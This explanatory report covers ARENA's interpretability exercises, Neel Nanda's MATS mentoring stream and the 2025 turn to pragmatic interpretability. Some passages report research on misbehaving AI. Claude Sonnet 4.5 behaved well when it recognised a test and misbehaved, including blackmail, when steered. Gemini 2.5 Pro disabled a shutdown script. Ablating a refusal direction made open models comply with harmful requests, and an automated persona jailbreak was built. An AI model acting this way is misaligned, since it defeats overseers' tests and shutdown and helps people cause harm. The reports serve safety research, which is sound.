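One early capstone, Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, went much further from the exercises. It studied a transformer that solves reinforcement learning tasks instead of continuing text. A decision transformer reads a sequence of states, actions and rewards from something like a game, and predicts which action to take to reach a reward the user asks for. Bloom thought such models could let researchers study goal-directed behaviour in a small, controlled setting. He began the work after another researcher, Paul Colognese, suggested it. He published it with his code and an app for reproducing his analysis, and asked for collaborators.

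Bloom probably took the first ARENA course, since he was advising others on their capstones by the second. He later worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute and returned to speak at ARENA 5.0 and 6.0. Few participants will have a record like his, but it shows how a capstone could lead to further work when someone kept going after the final week.

In a second capstone, from the 2023 course, participants studied where a language model stores the relevant information when it handles a long prompt, and how it gathers that information from different positions in the text. The question follows naturally from making a patching map of IOI, which has short prompts. Their mentor, Alexandre Variengien, had helped work out the IOI circuit. The group published a write-up, as did another that studied goal misgeneralisation in a network trained to solve mazes. Goal misgeneralisation is when a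 network learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. Other researchers had already examined the maze network, so the second group, like Variengien's, could start from something familiar.

Not every capstone was about interpretability. One 2023 project, which also had two mentors, built an automated attack that gets chatbots to adopt a persona willing to give harmful answers, and tested it on GPT-4, Claude 2 and an open model across 43 kinds of misuse. McDougall and O'Rourke said that the capstones had far exceeded their expectations and that several people had continued with theirs long after the course. However, they listed the projects that impressed them most, so the list is weak evidence about the typical capstone. Three of the four had named mentors. As with the hackathon winners, experienced help seems to have strongly affected which projects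 lasted.

A week is very short for a capstone project. ARENA thought many of the capstones in 4.0 could be published with more support, and planned to offer feedback, encourage people to write up their results and put them in touch with collaborators. But from 5.0 on, career talks and meetings took up part of the capstone week, and some participants in 6.0 and 7.0 asked for more time. The number who named the capstone as their favourite part fell from 8 in 5.0 to 5 in 6.0, 4 in 7.0 and 3 in 8.0, although the last figure includes the careers sessions. In 8.0 ARENA added a hackathon, which gave people another chance to run a small project of their own.

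### The free course, and other people's courses

Far more people have used ARENA's exercises than have attended the bootcamp in London. By September 2023, the site hosting the exercises had received more than 2,800 unique visitors, and over 300 people had joined a Slack group for those studying alone. Most of those visitors probably didn't get very far, as is common with free courses. McDougall also began publishing a monthly problem in which readers had to work out the algorithm inside a small network, much like the problems in the algorithmic section of Nanda's list.

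ARENA planned a virtual version of the third course on BlueDot's platform, for 20 to 40 people. Participants would submit their work each day, could ask for feedback, and would use Colab instead of ARENA's own machines. The course was meant to be full-time, with fewer exercises than in London. Someone who had taken the second course warned in a comment that it had required more than 40 hours a week. That workload is a fairly serious obstacle for people with jobs, who are also the most likely to need an online course.

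Other organisers could teach the exercises themselves. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, asked for parts of the material for its 2023 course, and people hoping to start an interpretability programme in Southeast Asia also got in touch. ARBOx, a two-week bootcamp based on ARENA's course, covered transformers, induction heads and the IOI circuit in its first week, then spent two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project. Nanda's MATS scholars used ARENA's exercises in their training, and 6 of 15 in one cohort put them among their three most helpful resources.

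So ARENA's balance between subjects affects many people who never attend it. A short course has to leave out most of the material, and ARBOx kept the interpretability exercises but gave reinforcement learning only two days. An organiser who wants to teach something else has to write new exercises, which takes much longer than copying a notebook that hundreds of people have tested.

After 5.0, ARENA decided that further improvements to the London course would be marginal, and that it should do more for people studying alone and for what it called "ARENA clones". It planned to record lectures, write walkthroughs of the main exercises and prepare guides for other courses' teaching assistants. By 2026 it had moved the exercises to a new website and planned to add user accounts and progress trackers. These changes should make it easier for people studying at home to find the next exercise, but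 they don't replace a partner who notices bugs or a teaching assistant who can explain why a plot looks wrong.

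## Neel Nanda's mentoring stream at MATS, 2022 to 2026

MATS gives participants a mentor for about three months, someone they can ask whether a strange plot is worth another week of work. People working through ARENA's exercises at home have plenty of good problems but nobody to ask. Nanda has mentored at MATS since around the time he released TransformerLens. He later joined Google DeepMind, where he leads the mechanistic interpretability team.

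### How MATS works

MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. It first picks mentors, who then choose from the applicants, so each mentor's "stream" can have its own entry requirements. In a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS argues that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. The number of places depends on funding, which depends partly on how much funders like the mentors.

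The main programme is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley or London. MATS offers participants in the January 2027 programme $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. Participants can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply get one.

MATS has grown from 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 to 120 in summer 2026, but it has also become much harder to enter. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a forum comment from inside the programme. The 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage of the application.

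### Thirty trainees, ten places

In the early programmes, most scholars moved from a training phase into the research phase by default, but Nanda took more people for training than he intended to keep. This worried prospective applicants, one of whom pointed out on a forum that people might keep a whole summer free and learn near the end of training that they had no place in the research phase.

In winter 2023–24, Nanda accepted 30 people for a month of remote training and took 10 of them into the research phase. The month ended in a research sprint, which helped him decide whom to take. ARENA's exercises were part of the preparation.

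By August 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers, and MATS's current page for his stream, *Neel Nanda*, gives the number as about 60. He listed the backgrounds of 33 people from his four most recent cohorts. Ten were machine learning PhD students, recent PhD graduates or postdocs. Seven were undergraduates, five were former software engineers and two were quantitative traders. In the summer 2025 cohort, five of the eight scholars had done very little interpretability before.

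### The application, step by step

For the round due on 29 August 2025, the procedure was as follows:

1. Applicants could study for as long as they liked beforehand. This time didn't count.
2. They chose an interpretability problem, from Nanda's suggestions or elsewhere, and spent about 12 hours on it, with a limit of 20.
3. They sent him a write-up and an executive summary. They could spend up to two further hours on the summary.
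4. Nanda picked about 32 people for a paid online phase of five weeks. The first three were part-time, with reading, talks and small projects that lasted a few days each. For the last two, participants worked full-time in pairs on a research sprint.
5. About eight people, chosen largely on their sprint projects, went to Berkeley for 12 weeks. They worked in pairs, each pair writing a paper, and Nanda met each pair for an hour and a half a week.

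The stream had no interviews in 2024 either. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the ordinary process that year, quotes a comment by Nanda saying that he relies heavily on a work task in admissions and gives weight to "quite different things" than other mentors do.

Nanda spends six hours a week mentoring four pairs of scholars, which gives each pair 18 hours over 12 weeks. That isn't much for a whole paper, so he needs people who can work independently between meetings. He describes his role as lending scholars his research taste, meaning his judgement about which problem to choose, when to abandon it and whether the evidence is strong enough. These skills take years to learn because feedback is slow and unreliable, but an experienced person can apply them in minutes. He had put some of the same judgement into his list of open problems, but he wrote that once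 for all readers.

The terms barely changed in the next round. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives a deadline of 23 December, about 32 places online in February and March 2026, and about eight in person from June to August. Neither announcement gives the number of applicants, so the odds of admission are hard to estimate. Across all mentors in winter 2023–24, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

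### What he marks

Ideally, Nanda learns something new from an application. In 2025 he asked for a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both. He said he valued good taste in problems, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism.

MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a page from an earlier round, has a more detailed version. Like Nanda's guide for beginners, it tells applicants to write code and run experiments. It also tells them to discuss the limits of their evidence and other explanations for it. Applicants can show creativity with an experiment that he considers good but hadn't thought of. He much prefers a small, rigorous claim to a fascinating one that the evidence can't support. He also looks for enthusiasm, but gives it little weight because it is easy to fake. He admits to preferring people who like the same research questions he does.

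This last criterion makes the process less objective than the term "work sample" suggests. Nanda advises applicants not to optimise for it, but he also publishes a long list of problems he is excited about and says he'll be more excited by applications that match his interests. Applicants therefore have a reason to choose a problem that does. By 2025 those interests had moved some way from the circuits in the exercises.

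Nanda strongly recommends that applicants use language models for both the code and the writing, since he wants to know how well they will do research with the tools they would really use. He prepared a text file of about 600,000 tokens, containing papers, library code and tutorials, for applicants to load into Google's Gemini. The file came from a larger collection that includes ARENA's tutorials. Applicants remain responsible for the quality of their work, and he rejects documents that read like "LLM slop".

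### What a solved exercise leaves out

On The Inside View, Nanda divided interpretability research into three modes: gaining surface area, confirming and red-teaming. Roughly, a researcher plays with a model until they have a guess, tests the guess, and then tries to disprove it. ARENA's exercises mostly teach confirming, because they supply the guess.

The following invented example shows what the other two involve. An applicant wonders whether a language model's activations show if it is about to answer a question correctly. They ask a small model who directed each of 200 films, and it gets 70% right. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation as input, to predict which answers will be right. On films it wasn't trained on, the probe is correct 80% of the time.

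An exercise might end with a plot of this result. But always predicting "right" would score 70%, only 10 points less than the probe. The model may also be right more often about famous films, in which case the probe may only be detecting fame. The applicant tests this by predicting whether each answer is right from the film's number of online ratings alone, and gets 79%.

So they build a harder test from 60 new films, pairing each film the model gets right with an equally famous one it gets wrong. Random guessing now scores 50%. The probe gets 35 of the 60 right, or 58%, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. The activations seem to carry information about fame, but this test provides hardly any evidence that they carry anything more.

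The result is disappointing after 12 hours of work, but by Nanda's criteria this application should beat one that reported the 80% and claimed to have built a lie detector. The applicant chose a question that could have had an interesting answer, thought of the control unprompted, and reported a result that weakened their own claim. They also had to explain this briefly to a reader with many other applications.

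Luck plays a large part in the task, because in 12 hours of research one person's first idea may work while another's equally good idea doesn't. Nanda himself calls the process "super noisy". The sprint lets him assess about 32 people again, over two weeks instead of two days, but it can't help applicants who missed the sprint because they were unlucky in the task.

### What his scholars published

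In one paper, Nanda's scholars used sparse autoencoders to study a better version of the film question. They found that models can "recognise" people and things they know facts about, which helps to explain why models sometimes invent facts. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, chose the paper for a talk.

Another group studied refusal in chat models, which are trained to turn down harmful requests. The group found a direction in the activations that the models needed in order to refuse. A direction is a vector *r* of length 1, and ablating it means replacing each activation *x* with

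*x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

If *r* is (1, 0) and *x* is (3, 4), removing the part of *x* along *r* leaves (0, 4). One simple way to look for such a direction is to subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. With the direction removed, openly available models complied with requests they would normally refuse. Removing it takes little compute because it needs no retraining.

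The method resembles the head ablations in the exercises and needs a similar control. A model too damaged to write sentences won't refuse anything, so a fair test also has to check that the model still answers ordinary questions. Nanda says the result inspired projects at several leading AI companies, including a Meta paper on how to fix the problem.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, which MATS lists among its publications, is more technical. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda wanted to trace circuits through MLPs, which the IOI circuit had left out. Features from a sparse autoencoder usually combine a great many neurons, each with its own non-linear step, so tracing one back through an MLP either produces an enormous circuit or mixes up what the model does in general with what it does on one sentence. A transcoder avoids this, and only a few of its features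 are active at a time. If feature *i* in one transcoder feeds feature *j* in a later one directly, its contribution is

(strength of *i* on this text) × (output vector of *i* · input vector of *j*)

The first factor changes with the text and the second is fixed by the weights. If the second is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6 on a text where feature *i* has strength 2, and 1.5 where it has strength 5. A researcher can therefore read possible connections from the weights alone, then run the model to see which ones it uses.

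The three trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. These did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness to the original model and how easily people could interpret the features. They then returned to GPT-2 small and the circuit it uses to complete a span such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. TransformerLens would have been an obvious choice for this, though the abstract doesn't name the software.

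According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Nanda mentored Joseph Bloom in the fifth MATS cohort, and Bloom formerly maintained TransformerLens, the tool that beginners were learning on. Bloom also wrote SAE Lens, a package for work on sparse autoencoders.

Nanda is slightly inconsistent about how many scholars publish. In one place he says all recent scholars have published a paper as joint first author at a top conference. Elsewhere he says almost all have, and adds that many of the stream's 30 or so papers were too recent to have finished peer review. Either way the record is impressive, but he had watched these scholars do research for five weeks before he chose them, and some of them would have published good papers with another supervisor. In the summer 2025 round, he also helped 8 to 10 of the people he turned down after the sprint write papers based on their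 sprint projects, and 5 found other MATS mentors through taking part. This suggests that he turns down some people who can do the work.

### A stream for mathematicians, and some others

MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes an interpretability stream with very different requirements. ARC is a small nonprofit in Berkeley that is looking for a mathematical theory of how to explain neural networks. Its mentors include Jacob Hilton, whose curriculum ARENA drew on. ARC requires mathematical maturity and a background in mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university. Experience running experiments on small networks is helpful but optional.

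Nanda's requirements are almost the opposite of ARC's. He tells applicants that they don't need experience in research or machine learning, and that people often wrongly think they need strong mathematics. The difference makes sense because most ARC projects are theoretical, such as inventing a method to estimate a network's average output without running it on many inputs, or finding a case where a proposed method fails. Nobody can learn the mathematics for that in a few weekends. ARC's scholars also meet their mentor for one to three hours a week and work in its offices, so they can get much more help than Nanda's.

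Other mentors in Nanda's area have asked applicants for different evidence. Nina Panickssery, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted people with some experience interpreting language models. Lee Sharkey, then at Apollo Research, asked for a project proposal. A proposal takes less time than finished research and still tests how well the applicant chooses a question, but it can't show whether they would notice an error in their results, such as a probe detecting fame instead of what it was meant to detect.

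In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and his mentor Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked in another stream, took up a question the IOI paper had left open. They searched for the inputs on which a published circuit differs most from the full model. The IOI circuit failed to behave like GPT-2 small even on some ordinary sentences from its own task. The paper is worth reading right after the IOI exercises.

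### Is an unpaid weekend a fair test?

Nanda defends the size of the task on the grounds that he cares about being meritocratic, and that this approach finds the best applicants instead of those who look good on paper. There is some evidence that it finds different people. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS replaced separate reviews by each stream with a central one, in which a language model scored applicants. The score for technical applicants was

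0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

with research skills counting for only 60% as much if the experience was in a distant field. This is hard on career changers.

*Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, part of an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions data, looked at 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through the central process. Fourteen scored below the cut-off, but 8 of those 14 (57%) were ranked by at least one mentor as someone they wanted, compared with 5 of the 9 who passed (56%). Mentors ranked none of the 892 other technical applicants who scored below the cut-off and had no special route forward.

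If Nanda did the ranking himself, which the analysis couldn't rule out, this shows only that his ranking matches his own preferences. The numbers are also tiny. But it's fairly clear that most of these trainees would have struggled to get in on the central score alone.

Other ways of choosing fellows don't have a great record either. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the same analysis, reports that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of fellows' work. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, most of whom did well on the test, so this correlation understates how well the test predicts ratings. Still, everything in the applications together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. The overview leaves Nanda's stream out of its comparisons between streams, so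 it is unclear whether a 12-hour project, which at least resembles the job, would predict ratings any better.

Applying takes twelve hours of unpaid work, which is harder to fit in for a parent with a full-time job than for a student with a free weekend. If, hypothetically, 300 people applied for the 32 online places, the 268 who failed would together have done over 3,200 hours of work, or nearly two years of one person's full-time job. Nanda also accepts existing work, which would help people who already have a hackathon project, but he holds it to a higher standard.

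The ordinary route can take just as long. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded spending 22 hours on MATS without getting an offer, 13 of them on questions from individual streams. The applicant to the 2024 programme spent 31 hours and received twelve invitations to interview and five offers. But both got far into the ordinary process, and people can drop out of it early. In its call for summer 2026, MATS estimated that the first form would take one to two hours. Nanda's applicants, by contrast, do all the work before he tells them anything about their chances.

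Nanda responds that he designed the task to be useful whatever the outcome. He says people new to research often learn a lot from it, and some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it enough to decide on a research career. This is plausible, since the task is much like one of Apart's hackathon weekends, which people enter for fun. However, he can only hear from people who applied. MATS noticed the same problem when it asked former scholars how low a stipend they would have accepted, because the survey missed anyone who had found the pay too low.

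MATS defends demanding applications in general on more practical grounds. It expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people, and mentors' time is scarce because 74% of them would otherwise have spent it on their own research. MATS would therefore rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, and it accepts that this discourages some promising people. This justifies a strict filter, but not necessarily one that requires all the work from every applicant at the start, since that could exclude an exceptional person who can't spare a weekend.

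Nanda's online phase is paid, so money is mostly not a problem for people once they are admitted. Time is still a problem, because the sprint takes two full-time weeks and most events run from 5pm to 8pm British time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. About three-quarters of participants don't go on to Berkeley, and Nanda warns that some find the competition very stressful.

Nanda could probably ask less of applicants without giving up the work sample. They might first send a page describing their question and the result of one quick experiment, after perhaps three hours. He would then ask the best hundred to finish the project, and MATS could pay them for it. At $30 an hour, the rate MATS used to set its stipend in winter 2023–24, paying a hundred people for 12 hours each would cost $36,000. That is less than two scholars' stipends for the winter 2027 programme. However,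 a page written after three hours favours people who already know the field, who least need an open application.

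## How the recommended first project changed, 2024 to 2026

Reproducing the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit still teaches useful methods, but by 2025 Nanda no longer thought that finding another circuit like it was enough for a research project. In a guide for newcomers that September, he listed such work among the field's past fads, meaning lines of research that became very popular for a year or so, made some progress and then ran into their limits. The list also included his own work on modular addition.

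### Why small circuits lost standing

Nanda complains that finding a circuit rarely led to further discoveries. Once researchers knew which heads a model used for a task, they wanted to know what each head computed. But a single head often does several unrelated things, and the methods of the time couldn't separate them. The first few circuits were still worth finding because nobody had known whether it could be done. After enough papers had shown that it could, a new paper had to use its circuit to reveal something less obvious about the model.

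He was harsher about tiny models trained on tasks such as sorting a list. Researchers already knew that some of these models were interpretable, and he doubted that finer details would carry over to real language models. His criticism applies to most of the algorithmic problems he had offered beginners in 2022.

In December 2025 his team made a broader argument in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would now work on problems it thought mattered for the safety of future AI, using whatever methods solved them. One obstacle it listed was self-repair, the behaviour of the backup heads in IOI. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, choosing each token partly at random, so the computation of interest no longer takes place in a single run of the network.

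Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models well before the announcement, by the time Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025.

### The case for the pragmatic turn

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and computed

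*v* = (activation on the test prompt) − (activation on the real-user prompt)

Subtracting a multiple of *v* from the model's activations as it ran made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said that the field's ambition of near-complete understanding had been useless here.

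The 8% is hard to interpret, though. Lindsey's team found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so the rate depends on which vector one picks. A large enough vector can also disturb a model for reasons unrelated to its supposed meaning. Nanda's guide gives the example of RMU, a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it relied on a meaningful direction, but later work found that a random one worked just as well. The Sonnet result shows that the 0% was misleading, but it doesn't establish how often the model would misbehave in real use.

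For the first half of 2024, the team tried to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. The numbers improved, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstructions needed to be, and Nanda thinks he learned little. The team learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders helped researchers notice things they hadn't thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

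From this the Google DeepMind team concluded that researchers should choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that would give evidence of progress towards a larger goal, and try the simplest methods first. In one case, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and warned it that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

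The team considers GPT-2 small and toy models so far from current systems that a researcher could easily end up studying a quirk of one small network. It will still accept projects on these models, but holds them to a higher standard.

A project by two MATS scholars, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, is closer to what the team wants. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of a reasoning model and its base model at each token. The models mostly agreed, and differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back over its work. Given the word "Wait", the base model could do this fairly well too. Perhaps training had mostly taught the reasoning model when to use abilities the base model already had. To test this, the scholars let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when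 it should backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The method resembles activation patching, since they moved one part of a model's behaviour into another model and measured how much of the difference it explained.

### Objections from both sides

Some readers thought the turn came far too late. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing sceptic recalled leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, because of doubts about the mechanistic approach. The commenter called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the community's reverence for Chris Olah. That judgement seems too strong. Nanda argues that researchers couldn't have studied a problem like evaluation awareness even a year earlier, because models didn't show it clearly enough. In 2022, researchers had far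 fewer alternatives to studying small circuits. The sceptic could fairly answer that they might have done other kinds of safety research.

Another commenter thought the team was giving up too much. They argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that a researcher who only accepts plans expected to produce results within ten years may never start on anything comparable. Others replied that most progress is incremental, and one pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress people were now worried about.

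The pivot still lets researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, after which they need a proxy task that confirms what they think they've found. They get one extension if they want to continue without one. Lindsey prefers to use such tasks only as a final check. In a project he mentored on what makes a chatbot behave like an assistant, the team explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding the direction in the activations that made the project work. Two weeks and one extension might not have been enough. But Lindsey's team has early access to new frontier models, where there is almost always something interesting to find, and unusually good judgement about what to pursue. Most beginners have neither, so the stricter rule probably suits them better.

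*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects more specifically that interpretability methods take extra effort but have to beat methods that only look at a model's inputs and outputs. The work that survives is then whatever outperforms them, whether or not it led to understanding. This is a real risk, though a proxy task can also test understanding. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and had teams compete to find it. Teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team without access to the model's internals came second. These results are too close to settle much, but a larger series of such contests could.

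The argument for the turn is convincing for anyone who shares the team's aim of making AI safer within about ten years. It applies much less to someone who wants to know how networks work for its own sake. The team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to stop working on it. A beginner's first project is also mainly for learning, so its topic matters less than this argument might suggest.

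### Nanda's guide of September 2025

Nanda divided a beginner's path into three stages. The first is learning the basics, which should take at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. The second is two to four weeks of throwaway projects that last one to five days each. In the third, the beginner works on projects in sprints of one to two weeks.

In the first month, the beginner writes a transformer and learns to use four techniques on a model such as GPT-2 small: activation patching, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and reading the texts that most strongly activate a feature. Nanda sends people to parts of ARENA for much of this. He considers the first three sections of its introduction to interpretability essential, recommends the IOI material, and says learners can skip training a sparse autoencoder. Steering vectors and direct logit attribution are optional.

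One of Nanda's exercises combines several of these skills. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 small on them, and subtracts the average activation on the sad prompts from the average on the happy ones. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations as it writes should make its text happier, and another language model can score the results. The learner has to try several multiples of the vector, because one that is too small has no effect and one that is too large produces nonsense. In a research project, Nanda would also want to know whether the vector works better than telling the model to be happy.

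The short projects are for practising skills that give quick feedback, such as writing an experiment or working out what a plot means. Choosing a good question doesn't give quick feedback, so Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" by extending someone else's paper. They could look for the refusal direction in a new model, train probes to separate true statements from false ones and then try to break the probes, or search for the secret word that a researcher has trained a model to hide. The last suggestion doesn't quite contradict the December announcement, which held such artificial models to the same higher standard as GPT-2 small. Nanda doesn't expect first projects to matter to anyone else, and he even tells beginners not to worry about fads at this stage.

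He gave strict rules for getting unstuck. A beginner who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends can choose another problem. Each project ends with at least an hour reviewing what went wrong. In the longer sprints, the default is to drop the project unless it is going very well. Anything good deserves a public write-up that includes some randomly chosen examples, to show that the results aren't cherry-picked.

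For the longer projects, Nanda discouraged toy algorithmic tasks, plain circuit-finding and small improvements to sparse autoencoders. He was more enthusiastic about reasoning models, strange behaviour in current models and practical tasks where interpretability might beat a simpler method. Linear probes had turned out to be a competitive, low-compute way to monitor AI systems for users trying to make biological weapons, and he found it slightly embarrassing that a decade-old technique was doing so well.

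### What changed since December 2022

| | December 2022 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the basics | 35–100 hours, by Nanda's estimate | At most a month, or about 200 hours |
| First project | Extend a paper, or try a problem rated A or B | Several projects of 1–5 days, often extending a paper |
| Models | Up to about 2 billion parameters | GPT-2 small for practice, then newer open models such as Qwen3 |
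| Library | TransformerLens | TransformerLens up to about 9 billion parameters, nnsight for larger models |
| Computing | Free Colab notebook | Colab at first, then a rented GPU |
| Help from language models | Mentioned for plotting | Used throughout |

The month is a limit and the earlier figure was an estimate, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, it is odd that a guide meant to get people into research quickly allows at least twice as long for the basics. Beginners have more techniques to learn than in 2022, when the list didn't include probes or sparse autoencoders.

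Larger models have become easier to use. Nanda wrote in *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* that anything much above 7 billion parameters was "completely not worth the effort" for a beginner. By 2025, nnsight, a library that wraps standard software for running language models, let people run some experiments on a 405-billion-parameter model hosted on someone else's machines.

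Much of the advice didn't change. Both guides tell beginners to write code early, start with something that looks too easy, and try hard to disprove their own explanations. Both also recommend reproducing and extending a paper as a first project. Nanda mainly changed the list of papers worth reproducing.

### ARENA's expansion in 2026

ARENA's exercises changed in much the same direction. Around the end of February 2026, Callum McDougall released eight new sets, each with one to two days of work. Three went into the interpretability chapter:

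- Linear probes, which reproduces work on telling true statements from false ones and on detecting deception.
- Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Attribution graphs, which map how a model arrived at one prediction.

The other five make up a new chapter on alignment science. The set on emergent misalignment covers models that become broadly harmful after training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. Another uses cases like the shutdown experiment to teach learners to ask whether a model is misaligned or just confused. In the set on reasoning models, learners replace part of a model's written reasoning and regenerate the rest many times. If, say, 80 of 100 continuations reach the right answer with the original sentence and 50 of 100 do with a replacement, the sentence probably mattered. A fourth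 set covers the personas that chatbots adopt, and the last covers investigator agents, which are AI systems that test other AI systems over long conversations.

The new sets also use different tools. TransformerLens is still part of the introductory material, but ARENA teaches attribution graphs partly with a library called circuit-tracer. For investigator agents, learners build a small version of Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, using inspect-ai, the UK AI Security Institute's library for evaluations. They then use Petri itself, and can now spend a day on investigator agents without reading any activations. Several exercises involve LoRA, a way to retrain a model with less compute by adding small matrices to its weights.

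### Building an attribution graph

The attribution graph exercises pick up where IOI left off. Their graphs use transcoder features, which tend to have clearer meanings than attention heads. Learners write the code from scratch before they use circuit-tracer, and the usual method goes like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt and use transcoders to find which features are active at each position, and how strongly. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into the graph as an error.
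2. Keep the attention patterns and the rescaling of the stream fixed at their values from this run. The input to each feature is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors.
3. Choose a target, such as the logit of the predicted token, and run a backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each number affects the result.
4. Do the same with each active feature as the target, then remove the parts of the graph that contribute little.

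As in the transcoder paper by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, a feature's direct contribution is its strength multiplied by a second factor, which here comes from the backward pass. The learner's hooks have to stop the calculation from passing through other features, or indirect effects would be counted as direct ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A feature for the Eiffel Tower contributes 3 to the logit for "Paris" and a feature for naming a city contributes 1, so their shares are 75% and 25%. The Eiffel Tower feature gets 4 from the token "Eiffel" and 1 from "Tower", and the city feature gets everything from "city". Multiplying the shares along each path gives "Eiffel" 60% of the total, "city" 25% and "Tower" 15%. If the learner removes everything below 20%, "Tower" disappears from the graph, though the model might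 still need it to activate the Eiffel Tower feature. That is a reason to test the graph by changing features and rerunning the model, which circuit-tracer makes easier.

Anyone who has done the IOI exercises should notice that this basic version can't explain why a head attends where it does, because it keeps the attention patterns fixed. That was the most interesting part of IOI, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. An attribution graph could show how the name "Mary" reaches the output but not why "John" doesn't.

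### What stayed, and how participants took the changes

ARENA added all this without removing the old exercises. Its seventh course, in January 2026, and its eighth, that summer, both still taught TransformerLens, induction heads and IOI. McDougall recommends building a transformer before any of the new sets, and says the introduction to interpretability, which covers induction heads, is very useful groundwork for some of them. But none of them requires IOI, so a learner can now go straight from induction heads to attribution graphs or emergent misalignment.

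ARENA reports that participants in ARENA 8.0 liked the new alignment science exercises and the new material on AI control, which covers ways to use an AI system safely even if it might be working against its users. The main complaint was that some of the alignment science sets took longer than a day. The interpretability week was still five days long but added activation oracles and attribution graphs to everything it had covered in January, which may partly explain why some people got through only half of it.

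The oldest exercise, building a small transformer from scratch, did at least as well as the new ones. Participants' average confidence that they could do it rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves a 10. One said the day spent building GPT-2 felt like learning "months of work in just a few hours".

### What coding agents do to a reproduced notebook

ARENA used to advise learners to do the exercises without GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant, because typing out the multiplications inside an attention head was supposed to help people understand them. McDougall now leans towards telling more people to use language models to get through the material faster, and to do only the exercises that seem worth the time.

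Nanda had been stricter about ARENA a few months before. He wanted beginners to use language models constantly, but while they were learning a new library, they were to use them only as tutors. They could ask a chatbot for explanations or quizzes, but they shouldn't copy its code. He also suggested telling it that someone else had written their work, since chatbots tend to flatter the person they're talking to. For research code, he recommended Cursor, an editor with a built-in assistant, over Claude Code, a more independent agent. Cursor made it easier to read what the assistant had written. He also said that before publishing, people should rewrite by hand any key experiment that an AI had mostly coded. He expected this advice to become outdated quickly.

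Both men rely on experience, and neither cites a test of how much people learn each way. Nanda's rule seems safer for a first transformer, because a learner who has never written one will have trouble spotting a mistake in an agent's version. Some mistakes are also hard to see. For instance, if the code formats a chat model's prompt incorrectly, the model may get only slightly worse, and the experiment will produce plausible but wrong results. By the third or fourth set, McDougall's approach probably saves a lot of time with little loss of learning.

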